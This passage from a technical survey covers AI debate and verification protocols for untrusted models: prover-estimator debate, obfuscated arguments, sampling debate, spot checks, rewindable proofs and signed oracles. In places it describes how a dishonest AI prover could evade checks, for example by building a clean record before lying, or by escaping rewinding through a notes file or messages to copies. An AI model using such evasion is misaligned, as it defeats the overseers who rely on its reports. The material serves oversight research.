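Most real arguments contain at least one unstable step. For example, before presenting several lines of evidence, Alice may have to spell out what the question means, and a mistake there can invalidate the rest of the argument. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including Bob. UK AISI calls this assumption unrealistic for debates in natural language. It expects intentional mistakes to do more damage than accidental ones, and suggests that a protocol that only had to prevent intentional mistakes could need less stability.

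Many pieces of evidence are also not enough if they share a source. A majority of 66 papers to 33 is arithmetically stable, but it is still wrong if most of the 66 rely on one faulty dataset. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving used von Neumann's method for making reliable circuits from unreliable parts to show how to build redundancy into an argument when there is enough independent evidence. The judge would still have to know that the evidence is independent, and querying people's judgments one at a time doesn't reveal this.

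Bob must know whatever Alice knows. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the 16-step example, she would lead the debate to the false step, say that Bob's 15/16 was too high, and earn 15/16, which is 60 times the guaranteed honest payoff. The theorem rules this out by letting Bob's circuit call Alice's strategy. In practice, Irving suggests using similar models and letting Bob read Alice's reasoning or context. He conceded that this fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. Even if the two models are equally capable, Bob needs more computation than Alice, by the factor in the theorem.

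The guarantee holds on average over questions. Bob's estimates pass Alice's tests across the whole distribution, but they can be badly wrong on any one question, and the 5ε bound doesn't identify which questions Alice gets wrong. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the protocol's reliance on a Stackelberg equilibrium. Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in a complicated way, so there may be no single honest strategy that he could learn and use against every opponent.

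The proof also doesn't show how to find Bob in practice. The construction has to check whether a test separates his estimates from the truth, which requires computing the truth, and that may take exponential time. The resulting circuit is small by the theorem's standards, but nobody can run the procedure that produces it. UK AISI thinks exponential time is probably unavoidable in general, and asks for natural assumptions under which polynomial time would be enough. In practice, developers would train Bob against Alice and hope that training finds good estimates. Guan and Hou made a first attempt with language models in *When Debate Fails*.

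### Has the obfuscation problem gone away?

Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. Barnes also called the title "a bit misleading". Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The corrected version keeps the title, though its abstract says the protocol mitigates the problem.

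Jacob Pfau of UK AISI was less ready to agree. He argued that if the protocol shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness, most people who know about the problem should find that significant. Barnes answered that it had always been a problem of completeness, because anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part, according to Barnes, is accepting long honest arguments while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same, and the new protocol doesn't do this for the examples in the original post.

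Mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in Bob's proof is right, but in the factoring example nobody can quickly tell which of Alice's intervals contains a factor. Barnes would like a protocol that uses this difference, accepting a long, fragile argument if the debaters would know where to look for a flaw. Prover-estimator debate instead requires the honest proof to be made stable first.

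Barnes was commenting on the 2025 definition, under which a chain of necessary steps could never be stable. The corrected definition allows such chains to be stable, as the example with four subclaims shows, but with ρ equal to q. The honest payoff then shrinks as fast as the number of branches grows, so long proofs still do no better than under exhaustive search, and Barnes's objection still holds on this point.

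Much then depends on how often honest arguments can be both short and stable. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find. For instance, a model might learn to translate a language from a large amount of untranslated text, and know what a sentence means without having an argument that a person could follow. But such cases may be rare. Barnes also acknowledges that the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

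Pfau proposed a way to measure this. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge doesn't, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't reveal which proof the textbook uses. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural, much as a researcher does when advising on what to try next. Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

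## How sensitive an argument may be

In prover-estimator debate, ρ measures how far small errors in the subclaims can distort the conclusion. Complexity theorists have studied the same quantity since 2013 as fractional block sensitivity, and a method exists for calculating it. In October 2026, Li and colleagues built a simpler debate protocol around that method. Their challenger doesn't need an enormous circuit or have to know which subclaims are true.

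### Hiding errors and looking for them

Let f be the rule that combines the answers to q subclaims, and let z be one particular list of answers. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing exactly those answers changes the result. To find the fractional block sensitivity of f at z, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0 and solve this linear program:

Maximise the sum of all w_B, where for each subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

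Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose optimum has the same value. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of at least 0:

Minimise the sum of all t_i, where the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Call the common value ρ. A liar who wants to hide an error can choose one sensitive block to falsify, picking block B with probability w_B/ρ, so that each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. Someone looking for the error can choose one subclaim to check, picking subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, and the choice will land in any given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. Neither side can improve on 1/ρ.

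Suppose the rule is that all n subclaims must be true, and all n answers are "true". Each subclaim is then a sensitive block on its own, and giving each of these blocks weight 1 makes the total n. In the dual, every subclaim must have weight at least 1, so the total is at least n, and therefore ρ = n. ρ also depends on the answers, not just the rule. If some of the answers are "false", the only sensitive block is the set of all subclaims marked false, and ρ is 1.

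In the vote where 66 of 99 papers support a claim, reversing the result requires changing at least 17 of the 66. The dual gives each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of 0, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.88. Spreading the block weights evenly over all groups of 17 supporting papers gives the same total. If two-thirds of the papers remain in favour as their number grows, ρ approaches 4, the value given in the previous section.

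In *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, Kulkarni and Tal (2013) place fractional block sensitivity between two older measures. Block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap, which is 3 in this vote. Certificate complexity is the number of answers one must see to be certain of the result, which is 50 here. Fractional block sensitivity equals, up to a constant factor, the number of answers a randomized checker must look up to catch any false result at least half the time. Checking three papers picked at random from the 66 is enough, because it exposes a false majority about 60% of the time.

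The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the claim also depends on a definition, so the rule becomes "the definition is right and most of the papers agree". The definition is a sensitive block by itself and gets weight 1, while each supporting paper keeps 1/17. A fragile step like this adds only 1 to ρ, bringing the total to 83/17, or 4.88. The best search therefore checks the definition 17 times in 83, or about 20% of the time, and each paper once in 83. Picking evenly among the 67 items would check the definition less than 2% of the time.

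### A challenger who samples

Li and colleagues imagine that an AI agent has carried out a social science research project. Alice claims that one of the agent's modelling assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. The debate has a sensitivity limit ρ and a fixed number of rounds d.

1. Alice answers the question.
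2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the combining rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at her answers. If it is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, in proportion to the dual weights. It becomes the current claim, and Alice must defend the answer she has already given to it.
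5. After d rounds, a person judges the last claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's.

An honest Alice always wins if she knows an argument within the limit and can answer every subclaim in it. To see why a dishonest Alice gets caught, suppose her answer to the current claim is wrong and she passes the checks in steps 2 and 3. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly. B can't be empty, because correct answers would have produced a correct result. Reversing exactly the answers in B gives the true result, so B is a sensitive block at the answers she wrote down. The dual weights in B sum to at least 1, and all the weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob picks a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After d rounds, the person catches her with probability at least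 ρ^(−d).

With 99 subclaims per round, five rounds and ρ = 4, the full argument has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final claims. One debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates reduce the chance of a miss to 1%, and about 14,000 reduce it to one in a million. Alice has to answer 495 subclaims per debate, or about 2.3 million in 4,700 debates. In general, for a question of length n and a debate of d rounds, repeating the debate on the order of ρ^d log n times makes the chance of a miss negligible.

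Each debate also uses one human judgment. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one in total, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion final claims. Bob could reduce the number of human judgments here too, provided he can predict people's verdicts and Alice answers repeated questions the same way. He would run the debates privately with copies of her and show the judge only one that she loses. This wouldn't hurt an honest Alice, because she wins whichever subclaims he picks.

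Sampling saves work only when ρ is smaller than q. A contract whose 2,000 clauses must all be acceptable has ρ = 2,000, so sampling it takes at least as much work as reading it.

The limit on ρ doesn't stop obfuscated arguments by itself, so the protocol also needs the limit on rounds. In the factoring example with ρ = 4, Alice could split her range into four intervals at a time and get down to single numbers after 499 rounds. Bob's chance of following the false branch to its end would be about 1 in 10^300. With a limit of five rounds, Alice would end up defending an interval with around 10^297 candidates, and no person could judge that claim directly.

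### One Bob for every Alice

Unlike the theorem for prover-estimator debate, Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately, and the same Bob works against every Alice. They conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both players.

This is exactly true for Alice, because she already wins every time, but only approximately true for Bob. If a naive Alice always puts her lie in paper 7, a Bob who knows her habit can go straight to it, while the sampling Bob usually misses it in any one debate. After 4,700 debates, though, the sampling Bob catches a false answer at least 99% of the time, so no other strategy can beat his by more than one percentage point.

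Bob's job is also much easier than in earlier protocols, because he doesn't have to find a false subclaim or know what Alice knows. He uses only the combining rule, the answers Alice has written down and random numbers drawn afterwards, so a far more capable Alice has no advantage over him. The judge's own computer could do the sampling instead of an AI model, and soundness then wouldn't depend on a truthful opponent.

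### What Bob has to calculate

For a simple vote, Bob can write down the dual weights at once. For an arbitrary rule, the dual program has one constraint for every sensitive block, and 99 subclaims may produce nearly 2^99 of them. Standard algorithms can solve such a program without listing the constraints if they can quickly find the sensitive block with the smallest total weight. If each study's vote counts in proportion to its sample size, finding that block is a knapsack problem, which computers solve quickly when the sample sizes are moderate whole numbers. But if the rule is an arbitrary logical formula, even finding out whether any block changes the result can be as hard as finding a satisfying assignment.

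Li and colleagues assume the rule is simple, fast to run and agreed in advance. A rule that is fast to run may still be hard to analyse, so in practice developers would also have to choose rules for which Bob can solve the linear program. Votes, weighted votes and short lists of necessary conditions qualify.

A dishonest Bob might object to an argument that is within the limit, but the judge can use the first linear program to check his objection. An optimal solution never needs more than q blocks, so with 99 papers Bob needs to list at most 99 blocks and their weights. A computer can confirm that each block changes the result, that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1, and that the total weight of all the blocks exceeds ρ. If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, Bob lists each of those 50 papers as a block of weight 1. Their total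 weight of 50 exceeds a limit of 4, so Alice loses immediately.

Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural because people should distrust any argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments all being right. The restriction is reasonable for a literature review, but more limiting for contracts and long proofs, which may have no version that is less sensitive to individual errors.

### Why no black-box protocol does much better

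The matching lower bound treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, has unlimited computing power and can talk to Alice for any length of time, but it can ask the human-judgment oracle at most m questions. Suppose that every step in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at the correct answers. Li and colleagues prove that some other oracle would make the opposite conclusion correct while changing the checker's probability of accepting by at most m·ρ^(−d).

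The proof constructs this second oracle by looking for places where the checker rarely asks:

1. For each final claim, work out how likely the checker is to ask about it. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. At the top of the tree, draw a sensitive block at random in proportion to the weights w_B. Each subclaim is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so on average the block attracts at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Some block must therefore attract no more than that share. Choose it.
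3. Do the same inside each subclaim in the chosen block, and continue downwards. After d steps, this leaves a set H of final claims that attracts at most m·ρ^(−d) questions on average.
4. Reverse the oracle's answers on H and leave all the others alone. Every chosen block was sensitive, so the changes carry through to the top and reverse the conclusion.

If Alice behaves the same way with both oracles, the checker cannot distinguish the oracles until it asks about something in H, which happens with probability at most m·ρ^(−d).

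For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the probability that a checker with 500 questions accepts can differ by at most 49 percentage points between the two oracles. A checker that errs at most 1% of the time with either oracle needs at least 1,004 questions. The protocol uses 4,700 questions, one per debate, which is less than five times that minimum.

Fractional block sensitivity also appears in work on randomized algorithms that have no prover. In *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions*, Ambainis, Kokainis and colleagues study adversary methods, which are techniques for proving that such an algorithm must read many input bits. They show that, for functions defined on every input, all the known classical versions give the same bound, which equals the fractional block sensitivity.

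The theorem requires each final claim to be checked with a different question to the oracle. If every branch of an argument ends in the same question, one answer settles the argument, however sensitive the combining rule looks. The theorem also requires every step to be sensitive, since a few robust steps would make the whole argument easier to check.

The bound counts both questions to real people and Bob's predictions of human judgment. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it, because in that protocol Bob predicts every judgment that people aren't asked to make.

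The tree is also fixed. Li and colleagues describe their protocol as "instance optimal", meaning nobody can check a given tree of this kind with substantially fewer queries. Another argument for the same claim might have a lower ρ or fewer rounds, and the theorem doesn't limit how many queries that could save. Alice has to find such arguments, and most of the practical gains may come from finding them.

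Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box model of human judgment. They doubt that classical single-prover methods will help, but leave open whether some weaker assumption would. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since he can solve the same problems she can.

### Many sources with one origin

The calculation of ρ assumes that the combining rule is valid. People have to confirm beforehand that correct answers to the subclaims would settle the claim, and a debater who proposes a split that fails this test loses. When the rule is a vote among papers, whether correct answers would settle the claim depends on how independent the papers are.

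Suppose 40 of the 66 supporting papers use the same household survey, which miscoded people's incomes. ρ is still 3.88. If Alice lists "the survey is reliable" as a hundredth subclaim, ρ rises to 4.88, as it did with the definition, and Bob checks the survey about one time in five. If she leaves it out, he never checks the survey, and he has no way under the rules to point out that a subclaim is missing. UK AISI would like to bring counterarguments back into prover-estimator debate, which might let him do so.

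In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a definition of the independence that voting needs. They model human answers as a noisy version of the truth. A problem is "s-supported" if every judgment in the argument can be replaced by s other questions, each very likely to be answered correctly even given the answers to the others. The debaters then take a majority vote over the s answers. Each answer may be wrong with probability at most ε/4n, which is 1 in 400,000 for a question of n = 1,000 bits and ε = 1%. The definition also works with answers that are right only two-thirds of the time if s is larger by a factor of about log(n/ε). The accompanying theorem relied on the old definition of stability, but the condition still describes what would count as independent evidence. The papers in the example fail this condition, because anyone who learns that the survey misled one of the 40 can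 infer that it misled the other 39.

Each source's error rate alone doesn't reveal such a connection. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* is a forum note whose author is new to the field and asks readers to check the argument. It shows that even a small correlation can do damage. If the errors of any two sources have a correlation of 1%, the usual variance formula makes 100 sources equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than 100. Suppose each source errs 10% of the time. If the sources were independent, the majority's error rate would approach zero as Alice added more of them, but with a correlation of 1% it can stay as high as about 0.56%.

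Detecting a correlation that small between two particular sources would take about 40,000 past cases with known answers. The note suggests estimating the correlation from audits of many debates with the same prover, and refusing to rely on a vote when the possible error is too large. A patient adversary could defeat this by building up a clean record first.

Dependence matters more for safety than instability does, because instability hurts only an honest Alice. Once the debaters use voting to make a fragile argument stable, the correctness of the new argument depends on the votes being independent. If they aren't, Alice can win with a false conclusion while every check succeeds, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Since questions to the oracle can't establish independence, the judge needs other knowledge, for example about what caused the evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether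 a person who sees just three pieces of evidence for a claim can accurately judge whether they are independent.

UK AISI lists the independence of evidence as a separate research problem, and much of that problem is finding definitions. It asks which form of independence a proof of soundness requires, and whether some condition other than s-supportedness would also make arguments stable. It also asks in which subjects the condition holds and how to test for it. The answer may differ between engineering, mathematics and the experimental sciences, and between evidence from large databases and abstract philosophical argument.

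UK AISI also hopes for threshold theorems about arguments in natural language. In the theory of computation, such theorems show how to build a reliable computation from unreliable parts, typically as long as each part's error rate is below some fixed value. No one has defined the "parts" of an ordinary argument precisely enough to state a similar theorem. In its agenda, UK AISI asks whether a weaker notion of independence would be enough for oversight methods that use explicit Bayesian probabilities.

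Another of its questions is whether debate can settle disputes about independence. In the survey example, Alice would claim that her 66 papers share no important source, and Bob would refute her by naming the survey. This works if the papers cite the survey. If the connection is less visible, such as a coding convention that 40 research groups learned from one textbook, the debaters need evidence about where the papers' methods came from. The judge then has to ask whether that evidence is independent.

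## Verification without an honest opponent

In the contract with one bad clause, a truthful opponent can point to the clause, while a verifier working alone has to search for it. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires both models to have the right incentives and equal abilities, and one of them to argue for the truth. Guan and colleagues add that overseers need such protocols most when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

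Supporters of debate hope that training will make honesty the winning strategy, but this requires the training to work on every question that matters. If both debaters are copies of a model with a blind spot, neither will raise the objection the judge needs to hear. The sampling debate of Li and colleagues already works without a truthful challenger, but each extra round multiplies the number of human judgments it requires.

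No protocol with a single untrusted prover can check every oracle computation with few queries. The alternatives to debate therefore need an assumption about the computation, the oracle, the model's memory or the people who supply the answers.

### Spot checks when a few errors don't matter

Chen and colleagues call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a carmaker has 100,000 customer complaints and wants to know whether most of them describe a brake fault, which only a person can judge. If 30,000 do, a model must misreport at least 20,001 answers to report "yes", so on these complaints the computation is ε-robust with ε = 20%. If the model does this, a verifier who has a person read one random complaint will find a false answer at least 20% of the time. With 21 such checks, the chance of finding no false answer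 is below 1%.

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement for human judgment, because people make mistakes, and an output that one mistake can reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, can make many tasks robust.

Redundancy doesn't help with the contract. If five people read each of the 2,000 clauses, they give 10,000 answers, and a dishonest prover only has to misreport three answers about one clause. The verifier would have to check about 7,800 answers to reduce the chance of missing all three to 1%, whereas reading every clause once takes 2,000 readings. Redundancy helps when the conclusion rests on many separate pieces of evidence, as in a vote among papers. Chen and colleagues leave a formal theory of this as an open problem.

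Checking answers at random is not enough by itself. The verifier also needs to know that the reported answers lead to the reported output, and that the prover has not swapped hard questions for easy ones. When all the questions depend only on the input, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and keeps a list of every question and its answer. It then gives an "interactive proof of proximity" that this list makes the computation output "yes". In such a proof, the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list, and very probably rejects any list that is far from every acceptable one. At the end, the verifier names the entries it wants to read, on the order of 1/ε of them.
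2. The prover sends those entries, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle.
3. The prover gives a classical interactive proof that the computation really asks these questions at these places in the list.

The classical proofs work here because once the oracle's answers are written in, the computation no longer contains an oracle. Suppose the correct output is "no". By robustness, the true list differs from every list that leads to "yes" in more than a fraction ε of its entries, so a verifier who reads entries from the true list will very probably reject. Steps 2 and 3 force the prover to send entries from the true list, so a dishonest prover fails too.

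### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Many investigations choose their questions as they go. Suppose the next question is about the garage's brake report if a complaint describes a brake fault, and about the steering report otherwise. Step 3 then fails, because working out the second-round questions requires the oracle's first-round answers, and a classical proof can't handle that dependence.

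A second proof of proximity can show only that the follow-up questions fit some list close to the true first-round list. Many lists are that close, and they lead to different follow-up questions. A dishonest prover can wait to see which second-round entries the verifier wants, then choose the first-round list that makes those entries most convenient. The guarantee in step 1 doesn't cover this, because it holds only for a list fixed before the verifier chooses which entries to check.

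Chen and colleagues repair this with checksums, which the prover sends at the start for each round's list. Suppose the correct answers in a list are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the prover can make one error without being caught. Changing the second or fifth answer makes the sum 4, so the sum alone doesn't show which one changed. Multiplying each answer by its position before adding gives 10 if the prover changed the second answer and 13 if it changed the fifth. Once the prover has sent 4 and 10, only one list with at most one error fits both. The prover may still have committed to a false list, but it can no longer switch to another. Robustness then ensures that the errors it can hide over all the rounds are too few to change the output.

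In general, allowing for k errors takes a checksum of 2k numbers. For a million answers and ε = 1%, k is 10,000, so the checksum is 20,000 numbers per round.

Chen and colleagues give the following resource requirements, omitting logarithmic factors and the factors for question length and desired confidence. Here ℓ is the number of questions in the computation, d is the number of rounds in which they are asked, n is the input length, and D is the depth, meaning the length of the longest chain of steps that must follow one another.

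| Setting | Oracle queries | Verifier's running time | Message rounds | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions known in advance | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε + n | D | Any prover |
| ε-robust, questions in d rounds | d/ε | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD | Any prover |
| ε-robust, with cryptography | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Constant | Provers with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | 1 | n | About log n | Provers with limited computing power |

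With a million questions known in advance, a depth of 50 and ε = 1%, the term εℓD is 500,000 steps of ordinary computing, and the verifier needs hundreds of human judgments. A computation that tolerates 1% errors also tolerates 0.1%, so the verifier could lower ε to 0.1%, which would cut the computing to a tenth but require ten times as many human judgments. Since people's time costs far more than a computer's, the larger ε is usually better.

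Cryptography removes most of the remaining work. The prover uses a hash function to compress its list into a short fingerprint, and can't change the list afterwards unless it finds another list with the same fingerprint. It proves that the list behind the fingerprint makes the computation accept, and then reveals 2/ε entries that the verifier picks at random. For ε = 1%, this means 200 entries. If more than 1% of the list is false, the chance that the sample contains no false entries is at most 13%. Repeating the protocol reduces the error further.

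The one-query protocol in the last row, which checks two committed polynomials at a random point, assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial instead of requiring robustness. The verifier makes fewer queries, but the prover needs many more. In the earlier example with a million gates and degree 100, the honest prover may need 10^8 queries to construct the answer polynomial.

All four protocols require the verifier to have a description of the computation. A carmaker can write instructions for counting complaints, but nobody can write instructions for judging whether a research plan is promising. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem how to check tasks that people don't know how to do.

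### Restoring the model to a saved state

Cross-examination relies on restoring a debater to an earlier state. Guan and colleagues use the same ability to check a single untrusted model without an opponent. Their method, which they call a rewindable interactive proof, applies to ε-robust computations.

The model first runs the computation and fixes a complete record of it, including every oracle query and answer. It then encodes the record with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of their entries. The model never sends the whole record. To read an entry, the verifier restores the model to its state when the record was complete and requests only that entry.

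Suppose the verifier asks for entries 12 and 417. In an ordinary conversation, a dishonest model could use the question about entry 12 to adjust its answer about entry 417. Restoring the model to its state before the first question prevents this, provided the saved state includes the seed for any random choices. The model's reply can then depend only on that state and the number 417. Every entry therefore has one fixed reply, as if the model had written out the whole record in advance, though the record may still be false.

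The verifier uses these replies to check that the record is a valid run of the computation. It then asks the real oracle a random sample of the oracle questions in the record. Follow-up questions are in the record too, and the model can't revise them, so the protocol needs no checksums and the number of oracle queries doesn't grow with the number of question rounds. For ε = 1%, 180 queries per run are enough to keep the total error below 1/3, and 26 runs bring it below one in a trillion.

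The verifier reads the description of the computation once. After that, its running time depends only on 1/ε and the lengths of the input and output, apart from logarithmic factors. The honest model's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The guarantee does not rely on cryptography and holds even against a dishonest model with unlimited computing power.

But it fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent with a notes file could write down that someone had asked about entry 12, read the note after the restoration, and adapt its next answer. It could also send a message to another running copy or edit a web page. The theorem allows a dishonest model to query the oracle, but it assumes the oracle is a fixed function, and a website that the model can change is not fixed. The verifier must also control the machine that runs the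 model, or rely on trusted hardware that does the restoring. A company that rents someone else's model over the internet usually can't do either.

A restored model works much like a second prover that can't communicate with the first. Guan and colleagues prove that rewindable proofs can establish exactly the same claims as proofs with several separated provers, but more efficiently. In the standard two-prover method, the verifier picks one of the first prover's entries at random, asks the second prover for the same entry, and compares the two. If the verifier reads 100 entries and the first prover has tailored only one of them, this comparison exposes the lie 1% of the time. Bringing the chance of a miss below 1% would take 459 repetitions. With a rewindable model, the verifier can check every entry this way.

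### Two experiments with rewinding

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol with a network that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels as the oracle, the same kind of network that Irving and colleagues used as the judge in their image debates. Each computation queried the network on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether most of the guesses matched a given digit.

| Views | Verifier's oracle queries (median) | Time to evaluate directly | Verifier's time as a multiple of this |
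|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 |
| 2^16 | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46 |
| 2^22 | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 |
| 2^24 | 78 | 3.8 milliseconds | 0.39 |
| 2^26 | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

At the largest size, direct evaluation needs 2^26, or about 67 million, oracle answers. The verifier needs about 76 at every size, and its chance of accepting a false output is at most 2^−40, or about one in a trillion. The verifier's number stays nearly constant because the typical computation tolerated about 31% errors at every size. One random check therefore misses a false output with probability 69%, and 77 checks all miss it with probability below one in a trillion.

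The verifier was faster than direct evaluation once there were about seven million views. This comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the network's guesses in advance, so each oracle query was a table lookup that took a fraction of a nanosecond. If every query required running a large model or asking a person, the verifier would be faster with far fewer views. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation.

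The experiment measures the protocol's overhead on computations that didn't need the protocol. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could settle a simple majority vote without a prover by sampling about as many views. The same is true of the brake complaints. A prover is useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or uses them to choose later questions. The researchers also selected 50 images whose smallest computations tolerated at least 12.5% errors, and they didn't count the work of saving and restoring the model's state. With a large model, restoring means copying the state, which the protocol does before every question.

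The second experiment compared rewinding with cryptography on an ordinary computation without an oracle. It started from Flock, a state-of-the-art system for proving that a batch of hash values is correct, and replaced the cryptographic commitments with rewinding while keeping the underlying proof. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. On the largest batch, proving time fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

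Part of the gain comes from not having to hash long strings or finish encoding entries that nobody requests. The rest comes from a lower security setting, which is enough because a model under the verifier's control gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees any failure. Flock needs a very large margin because a cheater who can test false proofs in private may try trillions of times before sending one.

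Recent results have made it more attractive to avoid cryptographic assumptions. *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*, a preprint of 28 October 2026, builds on the AI-written refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from earlier that month. Guan and colleagues cite these results as a reason for caution, since much of today's encryption depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. By Szeider's calculation, OpenAI's algorithm has no immediate practical use. The results also don't contradict the assumptions in Chen and colleagues' theorems. Those assumptions concern hash functions and a lattice problem, and they rule out only polynomial-time attacks, while a subexponential algorithm can be far slower.

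### Why the data can't always stay secret

A verifier may need to check an answer without seeing the data behind it. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the records support this conclusion, but the employee doesn't want to hand them over. Checking the conclusion requires a physician to assess the records.

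Cryptographers can solve this for computations without an oracle by using zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. No such method works for every computation with an oracle. Chiesa and colleagues' proof rules out even a much weaker form of privacy, in which the verifier may learn a good deal about the data, but not enough to reconstruct it or find other data that would pass the same check.

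The proof uses a table of random bits to represent the earlier example of a secret molecule and 50 tests. The table has 2^50 rows (about 10^15), one for each possible molecule, and 50 columns, one for each test. A 0 means the molecule passes that test. The prover claims that some row is all zeros, and the number of that row is its secret. Any given row is all zeros with probability 2^−50, so there is one such row on average, and about 37% of the time there is none. Someone who tries a million rows has about a one in a billion chance of finding one.

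Suppose no row is all zeros. A dishonest prover picks a row at random, say row 8,314, and pretends it is all zeros. Like the cheater in Barbara and colleagues' proof, it runs the honest prover's program with altered oracle answers for that row. It therefore sends the same messages an honest prover would send if row 8,314 were all zeros.

The verifier should accept these messages if the row is all zeros and reject them otherwise. The messages and the rest of the table are the same in both cases, so the verifier must look at row 8,314 to tell the cases apart, which requires knowing the row's number. A reliable verifier therefore also learns the number when the claim is true, in which case the number is the prover's secret.

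A second debater doesn't help. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only Alice knows it, we can treat Bob and the judge as one verifier who questions her. The argument about the table then applies to this verifier, so Bob and the judge together must learn the secret.

The theorem shows that no protocol can offer privacy for every oracle, but particular tasks may still allow it. Real test results aren't independent random bits, and some questions reveal little about the data. For example, spot checks on a robust computation would protect a patient if no single question identified them, but wouldn't protect the molecule, because even one question about it contains its full structure.

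### Signed answers

The proof assumes that the verifier must ask the oracle to know whether an answer is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove this need with a signed oracle, which returns each answer with a digital signature on both the question and the answer. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. For the molecule, the laboratory would sign its test results, and for the medical records, the physician would sign each judgment.

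Sending all the signed answers to the verifier would reveal the secret through the questions, so the prover instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has data and a list of signed answers on which the computation accepts, and that every signature is valid. Checking these conditions involves no oracle, so the classical methods apply. The verifier makes no oracle queries, does little work, and learns only that the claim is true. To prove a false claim, the prover would have to forge a signature. The construction works for every oracle computation, robust or not, if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

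The signer sees every question, so the data is secret from the verifier but not from the signer. The signer must also keep the key safe and sign only genuine answers. Chiesa and colleagues treat the oracle as a function that always gives the same answer to the same question. If people's answers vary, a dishonest prover could ask a question repeatedly until it got a favorable answer, so the signer would have to answer each question only once.

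Signatures reduce the verifier's labour but not the signer's. In debate, the provers predict most human judgments, and people make only a few of them. Predictions are unsigned, so a signed check of the contract requires a person to judge all 2,000 clauses. Signing is worthwhile if many verifiers will rely on the same judgments, or if the oracle is a database or a model that can sign answers automatically.

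The contract is therefore a hard case for all these alternatives. It is not robust, nobody can evaluate human judgment as a polynomial, and signatures do not reduce the 2,000 judgments required. Doubly-efficient debate still needs the fewest human judgments, but only if the opponent is truthful. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the row for the sampling debate.

| Approach | What it relies on | Oracle queries by the verifier | Computations covered |
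|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | A truthful opponent able to redo the computation | Constant, if the oracle's answers are fixed | Any that the prover can write out in full |
| Sampling debate | Valid rules for combining subclaims | ρ^d log n | Arguments with d rounds and sensitivity at most ρ per round |
| Spot checks with checksums | Robustness alone | d/ε, plus computing time of about dεℓD | ε-robust |
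| Spot checks with hashing | Secure hash functions | 1/ε | ε-robust |
| Restoring a saved state | Control over everything the model can remember | 1/ε | ε-robust, with short questions |
| Polynomial oracle | Secure hash functions and a hard lattice problem | 1 | Any with a low-degree oracle |
| Signed answers | An honest signer and secure hash functions | None | Any, with the data kept secret from the verifier |

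## Bounding the error when the judge is wrong or cannot cover every case

The approaches in that table all rely on human judgments or human checks, and people make mistakes. Some mistakes are random and average out over repeated judgments. Others are systematic, meaning that most people get the same question wrong. Some failures also go unnoticed because nobody checks the case.

Suppose each person errs on a question with probability 10%, independently of the others. The majority verdict of 11 people is then wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But if a misleading question fools 90% of people, the same majority is right only about 3 times in 10,000, and asking more people makes a wrong verdict even more likely.

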